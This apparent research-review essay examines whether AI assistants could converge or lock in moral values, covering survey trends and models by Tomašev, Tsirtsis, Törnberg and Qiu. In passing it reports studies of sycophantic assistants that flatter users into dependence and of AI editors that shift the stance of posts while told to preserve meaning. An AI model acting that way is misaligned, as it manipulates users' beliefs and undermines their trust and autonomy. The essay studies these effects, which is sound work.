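Word counts are a better measure of what authors wrote about than of whom they cared for. An author can use "justice" and "protect" in a defence of slavery, and "nation" in a plea for refugees. The counts also depend heavily on the kind of text. In Jetter's comparisons, universal words make up 0.26 per cent of the New Testament but 0.89 per cent of the United Nations' 2030 plan for sustainable development. A parable can teach people to help strangers without using any of the listed words. The universal list also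 has no category for liberty, which is central to many of the opinions that changed most in the surveys.

The choice of period also matters. In American English, British English, French and Italian, Jetter's measure turned upwards in the second half of the twentieth century, so the surveys began after part of the long decline had reversed. Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam tracked 304 moral terms in English-language books from 1900 to 2007, and found that trends differed between kinds of moral words and often changed direction. General terms such as "good" and "evil" declined until 1980 and then rapidly became more common, according to *'Moral polarisation' in Anglophone world* in *Cosmos*.

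In *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues used a more elaborate method to track which subjects people connect with morality. They began with modern data on which words people think of when they see another word. Someone who sees "smoking" might think of "addiction" or "bad". If 30 of 100 responses to "smoking" are moral terms, its moral relevance is 0.3.

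Nobody collected these responses in the 1850s, so Ramezani and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the scores from the contexts in which words appear in American texts of the 2000s. They then applied it to over 20,000 concepts, using texts from each decade back to the 1850s. For modern words not used in training, its predictions of moral relevance had a correlation of 0.67 with people's responses.

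The moral relevance of diseases rose over the 150 years. Supernatural beings, such as gods, devils and ghosts, remained morally relevant but became less so. The word "Axis" peaked in the 1940s, during the war against the Axis powers, and again in the 2000s, possibly because of President George W. Bush's phrase "axis of evil".

The method can date a change in moral attention, but its estimates for the past depend on links between language and morality that the network learned from modern data. It covers only American English, so it can't show whether societies converged. A rise in moral relevance also doesn't mean that people agree. They may start to see a subject as moral because they disagree about it.

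### Same direction, different speeds

Several of these findings are consistent with each other if countries move in the same direction at different speeds. Suppose 10 per cent of people in each of two societies accept some practice. In one, acceptance rises by 0.65 log odds per decade, the worldwide pace for acceptance of homosexuality. In the other, it rises half as fast.

| Years from the start | Faster society (%) | Slower society (%) | Gap (points) |
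|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 29 | 18 | 11 |
| 40 | 60 | 29 | 31 |
| 60 | 85 | 44 | 41 |
| 80 | 95 | 60 | 35 |
| 100 | 99 | 74 | 25 |

At first, the faster society gains more points each year and pulls ahead. Once nearly everyone there accepts the practice, acceptance can rise little further, and the slower society catches up. The gap is widest after about sixty years. Someone who followed these societies for only the first forty would see them diverge strongly, even though both were heading towards the same consensus.

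This account is an inference from simple arithmetic, and the surveys have not yet shown the narrowing it predicts. It does fit the growing gap between Canada and Hong Kong in views on homosexuality. It could also explain why divergence slowed in the later waves, since the gap in the example grows by 20 points between years 20 and 40 but by only 10 over the next 20 years.

Different speeds of change cannot explain the divergence on other values, because countries have moved in opposite directions. Between their first and latest surveys, the share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent, while the share of Pakistanis who did so rose from 32 to 49 per cent. The explanation does fit the same two countries' views on divorce. The average score for whether divorce can be justified rose from 0.45 to 0.74 in Australia and from 0.10 to 0.15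 in Pakistan.

The obedience question let people name no more than five qualities, so obedience may have gained in Pakistan partly because another quality lost favour. Even so, Pakistanis came to rank obedience higher among the things children should learn, while Australians came to rank it lower.

Countries can converge even when their values move in opposite directions. From 2000 to about 2020, the share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in children rose from 19 to 52 per cent in Hong Kong and fell from 53 to 47 per cent in Canada, which narrowed the gap from 34 percentage points to 5.

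Worldwide averages, such as those in the 94-society test of the argument model, can hide regional splits. Suppose acceptance of a practice rises by 20 points in ten Western societies and falls by 10 points in ten others. If the twenty societies are divided randomly into halves, each half will usually contain about five of each kind and show an average rise of about 5 points. If something similar happens on other issues, the average changes in the two halves will correlate strongly across issues, even though the Western societies and the others are moving apart. Researchers have to compare regions or religions to find the split.

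The same caution applies to everyday norms. Eriksson and colleagues report that the pattern of change was highly consistent across 22 societies, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. Alpha is closely related to the correlation between random halves of the set of societies, and it rises with the number of societies. With 22 societies, it can reach 0.94 even if the changes in pairs of societies correlate at only about 0.4 on average.

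### A baseline for detecting an effect of AI

Nearly all of this evidence predates ChatGPT. Jetter's series ends in 2000, and Ramezani and colleagues' series ends in the 2000s. The seventh wave of the World Values Survey ran from 2017 to 2022, with late data from India in 2023, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*.

The eighth wave of the World Values Survey began in January 2024, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*, but the European Values Study's *EVS WVS cooperation agreement* (2023) schedules the joint European fieldwork for 2026 and 2027. As of May 2026, the World Values Survey's news list included no worldwide results from this wave. Britain may provide an especially useful comparison. Its last survey was in 2022, and the Policy Institute at King's plans the next for 2026, according to its *Understanding shifting values in the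 UK and the world*.

diaNEOsis has already published the Greek results in *World Values Survey* (2026), based on interviews with 1,200 people in March and April 2025. Acceptance of homosexuality and abortion had risen significantly since 2017, and the share of people who would not want homosexual neighbours had fallen from about a third to 19 per cent. The share who said that men should have priority when jobs are scarce had fallen by about ten points, to 27 per cent. But the share who thought university more important for boys than for girls had doubled, from 8 to 16 per cent.

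Most of these changes continue trends that began long before chatbots. The answer about university runs against the trend, but nothing connects it to AI either. Data from a single country also can't show whether moral values are converging worldwide.

A second series could start from *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Cooperman and colleagues, 2026), which reports Pew Research Center surveys from early 2025. Pew asked national samples whether behaviours such as gambling and having an affair are morally wrong. Because ChatGPT had appeared more than two years earlier, the surveys can serve as a baseline only for later effects of AI.

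If AI had no effect, countries would probably still differ widely on sexual and family morality in the eighth wave, though the gaps might already be starting to narrow. A modest fall in value variation would therefore be weak evidence that chatbots are making values more alike, because countries changing at different speeds would eventually produce the same fall. Showing that people's chatbot messages had become less diverse would not be enough either, unless their survey answers had also changed.

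Better evidence of AI's influence would be if countries departed from their earlier trends, and departed further where more people had taken up AI. Values that had been moving in opposite directions in different countries are especially useful for this test. If Pakistani opinion on obedience turned towards the Australian view, and turned most among people who often consult chatbots, the change could not be explained by both countries moving in the same direction at different speeds. Researchers would still have to rule out other differences between those people and their neighbours, such as age, education and income.

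Another test is geographic. If people everywhere consult the same few models, the extra similarity between neighbouring countries should shrink, and the correlation of 0.35 should fall. It could keep rising if each region relies on its own models.

Any of these effects would have to be large to show up soon. The earlier rise in value distinctiveness was only 0.003 per wave, and researchers needed forty years of data to establish it. One more wave could reveal a sharp reversal, but probably not a drift as slow as that rise. A change within countries might be easier to recognize. Disagreement among citizens has risen in some countries and fallen in others, so a fall in most of them at once would be new.

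## A model of people whose AI assistants learn their values

Surveys can't yet show how AI is affecting moral values, so some researchers have returned to mathematical models to study how it could affect them. Tomašev and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, took the averaging models of DeGroot and of Friedkin and Johnsen and gave each simulated person an AI assistant that learns that person's values. They then asked what happens when the world around these people changes. Kanwal and Tran (2026) had already argued in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems help form a user's preferences as well as serve them. Tomašev and colleagues extend that idea from one user to whole populations.

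### Four forces on a person's values

The model represents a person's values, V, as a list of numbers, but one number is enough to show how it works. Suppose V measures how acceptable Daniel finds it to move an ageing parent into a care home. M is his assistant's estimate of V, and E is the level of V that would serve him best under present conditions. E rises, regardless of what Daniel thinks, if people live longer and most households need two incomes.

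Four forces change V at each step. Daniel's own exploration adds small random changes. His friends pull him towards their average with weight s, his assistant pulls him towards M with weight α, and his experience of current conditions pulls him towards E with weight w:

V(t + 1) = V(t) + random change + s(friends' average − V(t)) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + w(E(t) − V(t))

Meanwhile, the assistant moves its estimate a fraction λ of the way towards Daniel's current values:

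M(t + 1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t))

By default, α and λ are 0.1, and s and w are 0.05. Daniel, for example, might start at 0.5, with his assistant's estimate at 0.4, his friends' average at 0.6 and E at 0.8. His friends then move him up by 0.005, his assistant moves him down by 0.01 and his experience moves him up by 0.015. Apart from any random change, he ends up at 0.51 and the estimate rises to 0.41.

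Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", and they acknowledge that this use of the term isn't standard. Here α measures how strongly the assistant's picture of a user influences that user. Alignment usually means how well an AI system does what people want, but an assistant with an α of zero could still carry out every request perfectly.

They connect the two meanings by assuming that people trust an assistant that fits them well and therefore let it influence them more. The evidence for this is limited. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied people who repeatedly asked an AI model for relationship advice. Personalisation somewhat affected how receptive they were to the advice, but many of the study's effects appeared with or without it.

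### How far people fall behind

Suppose E moves in one direction at a constant speed v, and leave out friends and random changes. Daniel and his assistant eventually move at the same speed, each a fixed distance behind. The assistant moves by λ times its distance from Daniel at each step, so that distance must be v/λ. Daniel's experience pulls him forward by w times his lag behind E, while his assistant holds him back by α times v/λ. The difference between these must equal v:

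w × lag − αv/λ = v

Solving for the lag gives:

lag = (α + λ)v / (λw)

With v = 0.002, w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, the results are:

| Assistant's influence (α) | Daniel's lag behind conditions | Assistant's lag behind conditions | Gap between Daniel and assistant |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

At the strongest influence, Daniel is 120 steps behind instead of 20. His assistant still matches him just as well, because the gap between them depends only on v and λ. People in the model decide how much to rely on an assistant by how closely it matches their values. With the default settings, Daniel would use his assistant 99.8 per cent of the time in all three cases, so he gets no warning that he is behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

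They prove that, under steady drift, total error always rises with α, so any fixed level of influence above zero adds error. The amount added depends on the ratio of α to λ, because the assistant multiplies the lag by 1 + α/λ. If the assistant updated its estimate completely at every step (λ = 1), even an influence of 0.5 would raise Daniel's lag only from 0.04 to 0.06.

The lag grows if people also learn about the world through their assistants. In one extension of the model, the assistant's estimate partly replaces the conditions a person sees. If the estimate makes up half of what Daniel sees, his lag at α = 0.1 rises from 0.08 to 0.18.

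The main simulations followed 1,000 people with 60 values each for 10,000 steps, and people again did worse as α rose. But conditions in these simulations moved in a new random direction at each step, which is easier to keep up with than steady drift. For a single user facing only these random movements, the equations give a typical distance from E of about 0.006 without AI influence, 0.009 at α = 0.1 and 0.015 at α = 0.5. Large lags therefore occur only when conditions keep changing in the same direction, as they do when a population ages.

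### Sudden shocks

Tomašev and colleagues also moved E suddenly by 0.8 and counted the steps until the population regained 90 per cent of its earlier utility, a measure of how well people's values fit E. Recovery slowed as α rose, and was especially slow when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In a harsher test, they moved E by 1.5 at step 30 of a 150-step run. A population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, but at the end of the run one with α = 0.5 was still far from E and still using its assistants heavily.

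They describe the second population as trapped and treat the result as a model of value lock-in. But they prove in an appendix that the effects of a shock always fade, so lock-in in the basic model is a long delay. With the default settings and no random changes, a user covers half the distance to the new E in about 14 steps without AI influence, 25 at α = 0.1 and 80 at α = 0.5. When the run ended, a user with α = 0.5 would still have had about 37 per cent of the distance to go, compared with 6 per cent for a user with α = 0.1.

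The same calculation shows why people keep using their assistants. At α = 0.1, Daniel changes faster than his assistant does after the shock. The gap between them grows to about 0.26, and his use falls to about 70 per cent. At α = 0.5, where the influence is stronger, he barely gets ahead of it, so the gap stays below 0.12 and his use stays above 90 per cent, which gives less warning of the influence.

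Users may also fail to notice a gap because the assistant is sycophantic, agreeing with them and flattering them. Tomašev and colleagues add a sycophancy term, from 0 to just under 1, that shrinks the misalignment a user perceives. A gap of 0.5 would cut use to 29 per cent without sycophancy, but only to 78 per cent with sycophancy at 0.8. Experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) support the idea that sycophancy builds trust. Participants rated a sycophantic model as more capable and more moral.

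Oddly, use determines how many tasks the assistant handles in this model but has no effect on α. An assistant would therefore keep influencing the values of someone who had stopped using it, and sycophancy leads people to delegate more without changing what they value. Tomašev and colleagues mention a more general version in which influence depends on use, but they don't run it. In that version, people could escape the influence by no longer using the assistant, and sycophancy would matter more because it would keep them using it.

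### Groups with different needs

Conditions can also differ between groups. For example, two people who influence each other might be best served by different values, +1 for the first and −1 for the second. If the first settles at x, the second settles at −x by symmetry. The second person pulls the first toward −x with force s × 2x, and the first person's own conditions pull them toward +1 with force w(1 − x). When s and w are equal, these forces balance at x = 1/3, so the two people settle at +1/3 and −1/3. If social influence is much stronger than learning, both end up near 0, which suits neither of them. Tomašev and colleagues call this outcome normative mode collapse.

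In a static world, this loss of value diversity comes from the two people's influence on each other, not from their assistants. Each assistant's estimate eventually matches its user's values, so M − V becomes zero and the assistant's pull on the user disappears. The two people would settle at the same points whether α were 0 or 0.5.

The outcome also depends on who is connected to whom. In a random network, simulated people from ten groups merged into a single cluster. When they could reconnect every ten steps with the ten people whose values were closest to their own, the groups separated into distinct clusters.

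### Values set by the developer

Assistants do reduce diversity, even in a static world, if they all share some values of their own. Developers train their assistants to follow common principles, such as a published constitution. In an extension of the model, these principles have a fixed position C, which pulls on each assistant's estimate with weight c. The estimate then settles between the user's values and C, so it keeps pulling the user towards C with a strength of αc/(λ + c).

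If α, λ and c are all 0.1, that strength is 0.05, the same as the default weight on experience. If C is also 0, two people with best values of +1 and −1 settle at +1/2 and −1/2 if they never meet, and at +1/4 and −1/4 if they influence each other with a weight of 0.05.

Tomašev and colleagues analyse only a neutral C, halfway between the groups. If C were +1, the first person would stay at +1 and the second would move from −1 to 0, so the shared principles would change only the second person's values.

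Assistants can also bring strangers' values closer together by learning from one another, for example when companies train models on text that other models wrote. Suppose two assistants copy each other at a rate of 0.2 and learn from their users at a rate of 0.1. With the other settings at their defaults, the two users, who never meet, settle at about +0.38 and −0.38 instead of +1 and −1. The assistants' estimates are even closer together, at about +0.08 and −0.08.

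### Institutions that wait for the public

So far, conditions change whatever people think. But laws, schools and workplaces make up much of anyone's conditions, and they partly follow public opinion. In another extension, outside forces such as technology push E forward at speed v, while institutions pull E back towards the population's average values at a rate κ. The speed of change then settles at:

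v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

When κ and w are both 0.05 and λ is 0.1, conditions change at half their original speed even without AI influence, because institutions wait for the public. The speed falls to a third of the original at α = 0.1 and to a seventh at α = 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation, since people and institutions slow each other down.

People in such a society would find this hard to notice. With v at 0.002, their lag behind E rises only from 0.02 to 0.034 as α goes from 0 to 0.5, because E itself has slowed. A survey comparing public values with existing institutions would show them to be fairly close at either value of α.

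### Weakening the influence when conditions change

Tomašev and colleagues propose letting α vary. In their adaptive version, the assistant's influence falls when its user is far from E and returns to its usual level once the user has caught up:

change in α = −ηα × (distance between V and E)² + r(target α − α)

η sets how quickly the influence falls, and r sets how quickly it returns. Suppose the target is 0.8, η is 1 and r is 0.05. While Daniel stays at a distance of 1 from E, his assistant's influence falls towards about 0.04.

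Changing α alone can fail. If λ stays low, the assistant's estimate remains near Daniel's old values while he adapts, and the assistant pulls him back once its influence returns. In the simulations, this relapse was avoidable if λ also rose with the distance from E, so that the assistant updated faster during the change.

Both adjustments require the assistant to know how far its user is from E, the values that would serve that user best. Tomašev and colleagues concede that a real system would have to rely on indirect signals, and that very fast updating could make it oscillate. This remedy also carries a moral risk. If a country turned towards persecuting a minority, and E turned with it, an assistant would retain less of its user's older, more tolerant values just when retaining them could do some good.

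### What the assumptions decide

Much of the harm arises because the assistant has no information except its user's past. It gets no information about current conditions or what other people have learned, so it lags further behind than the user does, and a stronger pull towards it can only slow the user down.

This result reverses if the assistant also learns from E directly, at a rate of 0.2. With the other settings unchanged, Daniel's steady lag falls from 0.04 without AI influence to about 0.023 at α = 0.1 and 0.014 at α = 0.5. In general, stronger influence shortens the lag whenever the assistant learns from conditions faster than its user does. Real assistants can search the web and have a lot of information that their users don't, so the model's main result may not apply to them.

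There is some evidence that assistants keep relying on users' old preferences after those preferences change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. Some users' preferences changed after a life event, such as becoming a chief executive, and these users mentioned the event but not their new preferences. Language models then had to pick, from five replies, the one that best suited the user's current preferences.

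All 25 models in the main test did worse on preferences that had changed. On average, 29 per cent of their wrong answers matched the outdated preference, compared with the 25 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly. But changed preferences lowered accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points, and the models also made many mistakes about preferences that had stayed the same. In a smaller test of two newer models, adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 22 and 11 points. This suggests that λ is higher for people who tell their assistant when they change their minds.

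These were mostly everyday preferences rather than moral values, and Tomašev and colleagues didn't estimate any of their model's parameters from data. They also didn't define the length of a step, so a lag of 120 steps is four months if a step is a day and ten years if it is a month. To find out which is closer, researchers would need to measure how strongly assistants influence people and how quickly the assistants update, for the same values and over the same period.

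Using E as the standard of success is a deeper problem. Someone who opposed slavery in a society whose economy and laws depended on it would be far from E, and therefore maladapted under the model. If abolition later succeeded, she would become well adapted, though her view hadn't changed. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claims, that resisting social change can be a moral duty, and that their model can't distinguish useful change from harmful change such as the erosion of human rights. Their term for the speed at which E moves, "societal progress", is therefore misleading.

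The paper also lists other limitations. Values may not change in smooth proportion to influence, and some people react to pressure by moving the other way. A single α may not apply equally to all of someone's values. Everyone in the model has an assistant, and all the assistants and users share the same settings. Nobody in the model dies or grows up, so the results apply only within a generation, while much moral change takes longer.

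### When AI edits what people say to one another

AI can also influence people who never ask it for advice, by changing the messages they get from others. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics. They told the models to preserve the author's voice and meaning, then used automatic classifiers to score each text's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

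The models shifted opinions in consistent directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. These shifts correlated only moderately (0.41) with the opinions the models gave when asked directly. The models expressed favourable opinions of atheism, for instance, but tended to edit posts against it. A company that tested only its model's stated opinions would miss this difference.

To see how such edits could affect a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended Friedkin and Johnsen's model, in which people keep some attachment to their first opinions. In the extended model, people respond to AI-edited versions of each other's opinions. Suppose the average opinion is 0.4 and the AI moves each expressed opinion a tenth of the way towards 0.8. One round of editing raises the average expressed opinion by 0.04. Readers then adjust their opinions in response to the edited posts and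 write new posts, which the AI edits again.

If g is people's attachment to their first opinions, and m is the share of the original opinion that survives each edit, the final shift is the bias from one round multiplied by:

(1 − g) / (g + (1 − g)(1 − m))

This holds when everyone is equally attached to their first opinion and has the same total influence on others. In the example, m is 0.9, so with g = 0.3 the average ends at about 0.48. With g = 0.1 it ends at about 0.59, a shift nearly five times as large as the bias from one round. If g is above about 0.47, the final shift is smaller than that bias.

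Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran the model on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users. They estimated the AI's edits from one of the language models, but invented the users' opinions and how firmly they held them. When 60 per cent of users let the AI edit their posts on abortion, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-round bias.

The basic model of personal assistants has no equivalent of this bias. In that model, an assistant slows changes in its user's opinions, and this influence ends once the world stops changing. An AI editor, much like an assistant with developer-set values, pushes opinion in a fixed direction for as long as people use it, so it changes where opinion ends up. The two effects would look different in data. If assistants mainly delay people, heavy users should change their minds more slowly, whichever way opinion is moving, whereas if AI editing steers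 people, opinion should move in the direction of the edits.

A platform can alter such a bias with a single instruction. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested "Explain this post", a feature on X that uses the AI model Grok to add context to users' posts. They collected 1,170 of Grok's claims about 78 posts on abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Of the claims about pro-choice posts, 35 per cent supported the post's position, compared with a majority of the claims about pro-life posts. The main cause was a guideline that told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without it, the bias was no longer statistically significant. The posts dated from 2016 and covered only one issue, so the result may not apply to the feature in general.

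Nobody has measured the effect of AI edits on a real network. Tsirtsis and colleagues used classifiers to score the texts, and readers may not notice the differences that classifiers detect. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) compared a network of people with a mixed network of people and AI. Opinions ended up less diverse in the mixed network, but each network was run only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

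### Models that learn from different audiences

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) relied more on experiments to set their simulation's parameters. The simulation has 5,000 users who choose among four similar AI models. Users prefer the model closest to their politics, and each model then adjusts to feedback from the users who chose it. Developers limit the change by pulling every model back towards a shared baseline.

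In an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. To measure how models respond to feedback, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical language models on simulated feedback based on real survey answers. One model in each pair received feedback from an audience that was 90 per cent Democratic, and the other from an audience that was 90 per cent Republican. On new questions that divide the parties, the paired models gave different answers 12 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on the type of model.

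In the simulation, small initial differences between models could grow as each attracted a more distinct audience and learned from it. A single set of developer values, by contrast, produces uniformity. Mixing the feedback from all users before training largely prevented the differences from growing. In a small training test, complete mixing cut disagreement between paired models from 32 to 4 per cent.

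Even with this evidence, Törnberg and colleagues couldn't say whether real models will drift apart. The choices people made in the experiment could mean that they are very sensitive to small political differences between models, or that they are less sensitive and the differences are larger. The simulated models drifted apart under only some of these readings. The experiment also used existing models with their own reputations, so it doesn't show whether people would notice and act on differences that arise only from feedback.

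## Feedback between a shared language model and its users

Millions of people can also share a single model that learns from all of them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that such a population can become certain of a false belief, because the model repeats people's own opinions to them and they mistake the repetition for independent support. As evidence, the paper offers a theorem, a simulation and an analysis of a year of chatbot conversations.

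### Counting the same evidence twice

The theorem concerns N agents (one model and its N − 1 users) that all estimate an unknown quantity μ. At each step, every agent makes a new, noisy measurement of μ. Each agent has a private belief, which is the average of its own measurements, and an aggregate belief, which also includes information it receives from other agents. Users receive only the model's aggregate belief, and the model receives every user's aggregate belief.

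Each belief has a precision, which can be treated here as the number of measurements that seem to support it. Someone who combines two independent sources should add their precisions. The model and its users do this, but they first discount for trust, with the model multiplying each user's precision by λ₁ and each user multiplying the model's by λ₂. A user with λ₂ = 0.1 treats a claim that the model bases on 50 measurements as if it were based on five.

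But the sources aren't independent. Suppose each of 100 users has made one measurement, the model has made none, and trust is 0.2 in both directions. The users' reports raise the model's confidence to the equivalent of 100 × 0.2 = 20 measurements. Each user then adds 0.2 × 20 = 4 to their own measurement, for a total of 5. When the users report back, the model's confidence rises to 0.2 × 500 = 100 measurements, and each user's rises to 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 21. After four exchanges in total, each user is as confident as if they had made 341 measurements, although the whole group made only 100. If trust is 0.05 in both directions, each user's confidence levels off at 1.33 measurements.

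Each exchange multiplies the echo by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, which is 4 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Qiu and colleagues show that everyone's belief converges on μ if this number is 1 or less, but almost surely never does if it is above 1. With 100 users, trust just above 0.1 each way is enough to push the number above 1. The result also covers trust that differs between users or changes slowly.

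The published theorem mistakenly uses the symbol for the private belief. The proof is about the aggregate belief, and the result holds only for that. The private belief is an average of more and more independent measurements, so it approaches μ however much people trust the model.

With a billion users, the threshold would fall to about 0.00003 in each direction. In a footnote, Qiu and colleagues warn against concluding that popular chatbots crossed it long ago, because people tend to trust less as groups grow. A poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. If the model divides its trust equally among its users, so that λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the size of the group cancels out. Lock-in then requires λ₂ above 1, which means that people trust the model more than themselves. The theorem therefore can't show that any real system is above the threshold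 without measurements of both kinds of trust, and Qiu and colleagues don't estimate either.

In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people discussed an issue with a model that disagreed with them. The average gap between their positions shrank from 3.46 to 1.71 points on the rating scale, mostly because the model's position changed, while human opinions hardly did. This shift happened during a chat rather than in training, but it makes it easy for users to mistake the model's agreement for an independent opinion.

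### How wrong the final belief is

In the theorem, a "false" belief is any belief that isn't exactly μ, and the equations imply that the error can be small. Above the threshold, the group ends up with a weighted average of everyone's measurements, with the earliest counting most. With 100 users and trust of 0.2 each way, measurements after the tenth step make up about a thousandth of the result. But the first few steps contain hundreds of measurements, so the final belief typically misses μ by about 8 per cent of the typical error in one measurement. Someone who never consulted the model would need well over a hundred measurements to do as well, though their estimate would keep improving as they took more.

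The greater harm is that the group stops learning while its confidence grows without limit. If the early measurements shared a bias that later ones lacked, or if μ changed after the first few steps, people working alone would adjust and the group would not. In Tomašev and colleagues' basic model of personal assistants, people adapt late to new conditions, but here they would hardly adapt at all.

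Agents could avoid this problem by subtracting their own earlier contribution from what they hear. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes a way to train language models to distinguish relayed reports from new evidence. This training reduced amplification in a simulated feedback loop. Users would find it harder to subtract their own contribution, because a chatbot's answer doesn't show how much of it came from people like them.

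The theorem also assumes that people keep making measurements. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's economic model of "knowledge collapse" drops this assumption. In the model, AI agents save people the effort of learning for themselves, but that effort would also have added to what everyone knows. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel, 2026) argues that such a collapse is possible but not guaranteed, and cites a 25 per cent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. If users of a shared language model stopped gathering evidence, there would be nothing new to correct its errors, even in a feedback loop below the threshold.

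### When there may be no true answer

A moral realist could treat people's moral intuitions as noisy measurements of a moral fact. But the theorem applies only if the errors are independent and average out to zero, and people raised in the same culture share many of their errors. In a society of slaveholders, someone who averaged a lifetime of their own intuitions about slavery would probably get the wrong answer, with or without AI.

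If there are no moral facts, nobody can be locked into a false moral belief. Qiu and colleagues say that in domains without objective truth, a population may instead converge on harmful beliefs, such as racism. That could happen, but their theorem gives no reason to expect harmful beliefs rather than good ones, because its equations include no measure of harm.

Part of the result still holds if each person has a μ of their own, such as the view they would reach after long reflection on their life, and their experiences serve as the measurements. If the model has no evidence of its own and (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1, the equations imply that people keep a fraction 1 − (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ of their distance from the average. With 100 users, they keep 75 per cent of it when trust is 0.05 each way, and 19 per cent when it is 0.09. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is above 1, they keep none of it and everyone ends up with the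 same view. Value diversity can therefore disappear even if no single view is correct. This version still assumes that people grow more certain of a value each time they hear it repeated, as they would with a measurement.

Even if there are no moral facts, we can also ask whose values the group ends up with. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI to DeGroot's averaging model. The AI trains on a weighted average of people's beliefs, and people give some weight to its output. Nobody's confidence grows in this model. The population still reaches a consensus, but the AI changes how much each person's starting belief counts towards it.

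Suppose a majority is twice as large as a minority, and two people are ten times as likely to be linked if they belong to the same group. The majority makes up 67 per cent of the population but, without AI, has 78 per cent of the influence on the consensus. Now suppose everyone gives the AI a weight of 0.1, and the AI keeps half of its previous output at each step. If its training data reflect the population, the majority's influence falls to 73 per cent. If 90 per cent of the training weight is on the majority, the majority's influence rises to 83 per cent.

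Acemoglu and colleagues judge a consensus by how close it comes to a factual truth. They find that when the AI retrains quickly, practically no choice of training weights reliably improves on having no AI, given uncertainty about how divided the society is and how much each group relies on the AI. When it retrains slowly enough, some choices do. Using a separate AI for each topic, which learns from the group that knows about that topic, always helps. This result is harder to apply to morality, because groups disagree about who the experts are.

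### The simulation

Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop in words instead of numbers. They used GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to play 100 agents with opinions on four topics from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views. The topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier.

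In each round, every agent consulted an "authority", also played by GPT-4.1-nano, and then updated its opinion. The instructions described the authority as an expert, but it drew its opinions from the agents. A larger model scored each opinion from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end.

On each of the four topics, opinions clustered near either 0.1 or 0.9, and this held across eight runs. On Ginsburg, the agents started in two camps with an average opinion near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9.

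The convergence fits the theory, but the extreme end points may come from the instructions. Agents were told to take an "unambiguous stance" and not to call the issue complex, which made it hard for them to settle in the middle. In another simulation, *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a model instructed to be neutral pulled groups away from extreme views. The agents in the lock-in simulation also never received new evidence. Agreement becomes lock-in only if people would resist such evidence, so the simulation couldn't distinguish lock-in from ordinary agreement. Qiu and colleagues suggest adding new evidence in future work.

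Language models may also be poor stand-ins for people here. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, had six models imitate 391 British participants who read Reddit comments on three topics. The models chose neutral positions too often, shifted position more often than the participants but by smaller amounts, and couldn't predict which comments people would find convincing. Small shifts in almost every round could make simulated opinions converge steadily in a way that real people's opinions would not, since people often don't change their views at all.

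### A year of chatbot conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its creators gave people free access to the models in exchange for permission to share the text. The study used a version with 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. If the feedback loop exists, users' messages should become less diverse, and the decline should speed up when the site switches to a new model version trained on more recent human data.

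The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated, then used language models to extract about 5.4 million concepts, such as "climate change", from the rest. They grouped similar concepts into small clusters and grouped those into larger ones, forming a tree. The main analysis covers the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

To measure diversity, they considered pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest cluster that contained both. They divided the size of the whole tree by the size of that cluster and averaged this ratio over all pairs. The score, which they call lineage diversity, is:

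D = 1 − log(average ratio) / log(size of the tree)

In a tree of 10,000 concepts, D is 0 if all the concepts in the messages are identical, 0.5 if the smallest cluster containing both members of a pair always has 100 concepts, and 1 if that cluster is always the whole tree.

Exact repeats have a large effect on this score. If one pair in a hundred is identical and the other 99 are completely unrelated, D is again about 0.5, so a burst of messages about one news story could lower D sharply. The score also reflects only the subjects people raise, regardless of their positions. Two people who ask for help with opposite sides of the abortion debate contribute the same concepts, so D can fall while their opinions move further apart.

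Over the whole period, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. Both trends were statistically significant. Across all concepts, diversity fell for both models.

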